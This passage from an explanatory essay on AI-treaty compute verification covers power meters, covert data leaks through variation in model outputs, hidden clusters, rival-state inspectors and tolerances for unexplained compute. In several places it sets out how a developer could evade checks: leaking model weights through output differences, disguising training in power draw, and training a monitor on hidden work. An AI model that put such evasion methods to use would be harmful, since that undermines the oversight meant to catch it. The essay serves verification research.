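- It cannot find undeclared clusters.

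AI models can give slightly different answers to the same request. This leaves a large gap in verification, because a developer could hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recent software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, which would close most of this gap.

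The device is meant to keep the results of hidden computation from leaving the cluster, but it does not directly stop the computation, so a developer could still train a secret model and keep it inside. To rule that out, a certifier has to check enough of the recorded work to show that the chips had no time for anything else.

### What power meters can show

Certifiers could also measure electricity use, because every operation uses some energy. They could read the chips' own activity counters instead, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the operator controls those chips. An outside meter avoids this problem, but it does not measure how many operations the chips performed with that electricity.

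The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work with unusually little energy and use the energy saved for a hidden job. Kimpson and colleagues measured Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much computation a meter could miss, as a share of the machine's peak capacity. The last column applies their shares to the example, where peak capacity is 25.9 units.

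| Conditions | Hidden compute a meter cannot rule out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 116% of peak capacity | 30 units |
| An evasive schedule | At least 41% | 10.6 units |
| The most restrictions on the operator | 5.9% | 1.5 units |

The worst case exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs faster. The figures in the last column are rough, since the example uses faster chips and the result depends on how heavily they are used. Even the strictest conditions leave room for more than the one unit the regulator needs to rule out. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, so a meter cannot replace the other checks.

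Meters are better at identifying the kind of work than at counting operations. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns the patterns of permitted work and flags anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

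At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate. A certifier could respond only when many chips raise an alarm together, as they might during a large training run. A more serious weakness is that if the operator secretly runs training while the monitor is learning, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Somebody therefore has to certify the reference recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read the code while taking the first measurements, and rely on the meter afterwards.

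*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day.

In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If this holds for large runs, a disguised run would need 1.9 to 3.7 units of compute to match an ordinary one-unit run. A run that size would be much harder to fit into the remainder, so meters and compute accounting may work better together than either alone.

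### Work that outsiders may not see

Re-running a workload requires the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running workloads in a "trusted cluster". The certifier would supply and guard the computers, and the developer would control what information leaves the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail. Security features inside AI chips could also keep the data private, but they have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own versions of such technology and those of its rival AMD.

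Hashes can reveal secrets too. If each hash covered a single token (a word or part of one), an auditor could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message.

Confidentiality can make a true claim impossible to certify. Some AI developers offer a service that keeps no record of customers' requests, which a hospital might choose to protect its patients' privacy. The developer then has nothing for a certifier to re-run. If the 1.5 uncertified units in the example were work of this kind, the certified-only rule would penalise the developer for protecting its customers' privacy.

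Large customers could keep their own records and show them when asked. Baker and colleagues also consider letting small customers vouch for their own use, since a large deception would then need many people to cooperate. This departs slightly from the certified-only rule. One weakness is that customers might not notice if they were served a slightly smaller model, and the compute saved could go to other work.

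Communication limits avoid much of this problem. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while a small group can answer text requests on its own. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. In their example, one group would need more than six years to complete a prohibited run.

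An inspector could then exclude the chips from the account without seeing their code or estimating how much they recompute. This would certify what the chips cannot do instead of what they did. This approach would hamper some legitimate work, such as video processing, and better methods for training across slow links could defeat it.

### Clusters nobody has declared

Even a perfect account of known data centres would not reveal chips elsewhere, a problem the IAEA encountered with Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a prohibited run at the speed in the example. The last column comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

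| Chips | Time for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | How easy the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 29 days | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 9 to 10 months | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Over 8 years | May be quite difficult |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips. A cluster just below that size could finish a dangerous training run in about a month, and several smaller clusters might work together. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training runs get smaller, finding hidden clusters is the first part of verification to become unworkable.

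Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings because so few companies can make the most advanced chips. Only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and one firm makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips that people already own.

That search would still be large. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Many of these probably belong to ordinary companies, but 10,000 chips would be only 0.2% of them.

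### Certifiers between rival states

Rival states find it difficult even to choose a certifier. Nuclear agreements offer two models. The IAEA inspects for many countries at once, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons directly.

A rival country's inspectors count as a third party because the claimant does not control them, but their incentive is the opposite of that of Gujarat's auditors, who gained by passing the plants that hired them. A rival may gain by withholding a certificate, because that could force the other country to pause its AI work. Under a certified-only rule, the rival could withhold it by calling the evidence inadequate, without having to prove anything.

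An international inspectorate would have less reason to do this, but it would still need equipment that both sides trust. To repeat a job exactly, it may need the same chips the developer used, and one side may suspect the manufacturer of hiding a flaw in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could also convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware, so the inspectors can compare results. Cankaya and colleagues' device would help with the records, because either side could check a hash without relying on the other's processor.

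A treaty could give an international body the final decision and let each side watch its work. It should also let inspectors use evidence that does not depend on new technology, such as private interviews with staff. Hundreds of people typically work on a large AI project, so it would be hard to hide one from everyone who might report it. An interview can expose a false declaration, but employees' silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, especially where the state can punish them for speaking.

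### What to do about an unexplained remainder

A regulator can ignore an ordinary claim without assuming the worst, but in compute accounting, ignoring a claim has almost the same effect as assuming the worst. If the regulator ignores the developer's explanation of how it used 1.5 units of compute, those units are added to the unexplained remainder, which counts as compute that could have gone to a prohibited run. A certified-only rule for negative claims is therefore close to adverse treatment.

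Some suspicion is reasonable because the developer controls the chips and the records. Unexplained compute should lead to more checking, as a missing ballot should in an election audit, but it should not by itself lead to a penalty.

Suppose 1,000 data centres have meters as accurate as the simulated one, and ten of the centres are secretly training without disguising the workload. The meters would raise about ten correct alarms and ten false ones. A regulator that punished every flagged data centre would be wrong about half the time. But if it investigated all 20, it would probably find most of the violations without having to investigate the other 980.

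Baker and colleagues note that an inspectorate could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens with nuclear agreements. That is fair to a developer that could have let the inspectors in, but not to one that lacks records because its customers had a lawful reason not to keep them.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps for ambiguous findings. The inspectorate first asks for an explanation, then checks more samples from the suspicious chips, and then asks for deeper access. In an extreme case, it can demand a pause. At $2 an hour per chip, turning off the cluster in the example would cost about $4.8 million a day, so a pause needs stronger evidence than a gap in the accounts.

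The regulator also needs a tolerance, an amount of compute that a developer may leave unexplained. It must be larger than the normal measurement error but smaller than a prohibited run. If the certifier consistently overestimates the total by 5%, an honest developer will seem to have 0.5 units unexplained after one month. A tolerance of 0.9 units would allow for that. After three months, the same error reaches 1.6 units, which is more than a prohibited run, so no tolerance can both protect honest developers and rule out a hidden run.

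Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could combine unexplained compute at a known site with a small hidden cluster, so they suggest halving the limits to leave a margin. In the example, that would reduce the tolerance to 0.5 units, and the developer with 0.9 units unexplained would fail again. The regulator could make the measurements more accurate, use communication limits to remove chips from the account, or prohibit only larger runs. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, the developer could leave about 8% of a full year's work on the cluster unexplained.

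A cure period suits compute accounting better than it suited the Croydon ballots, because a developer that has kept its records can still have the work re-run months later. Meanwhile, the regulator could let the chips keep running with limits on their communication, which would prevent a new prohibited run. These limits would not undo a run that had already finished, so the developer should also have to keep the records and models from the disputed period where inspectors can examine them.

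These checks are not ready for a certified-only rule. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of work. Under such a rule today, an honest developer could get a certificate for the chips at a known site and perhaps for some of its workloads, but it would have no reliable way to certify that it had trained nothing else.
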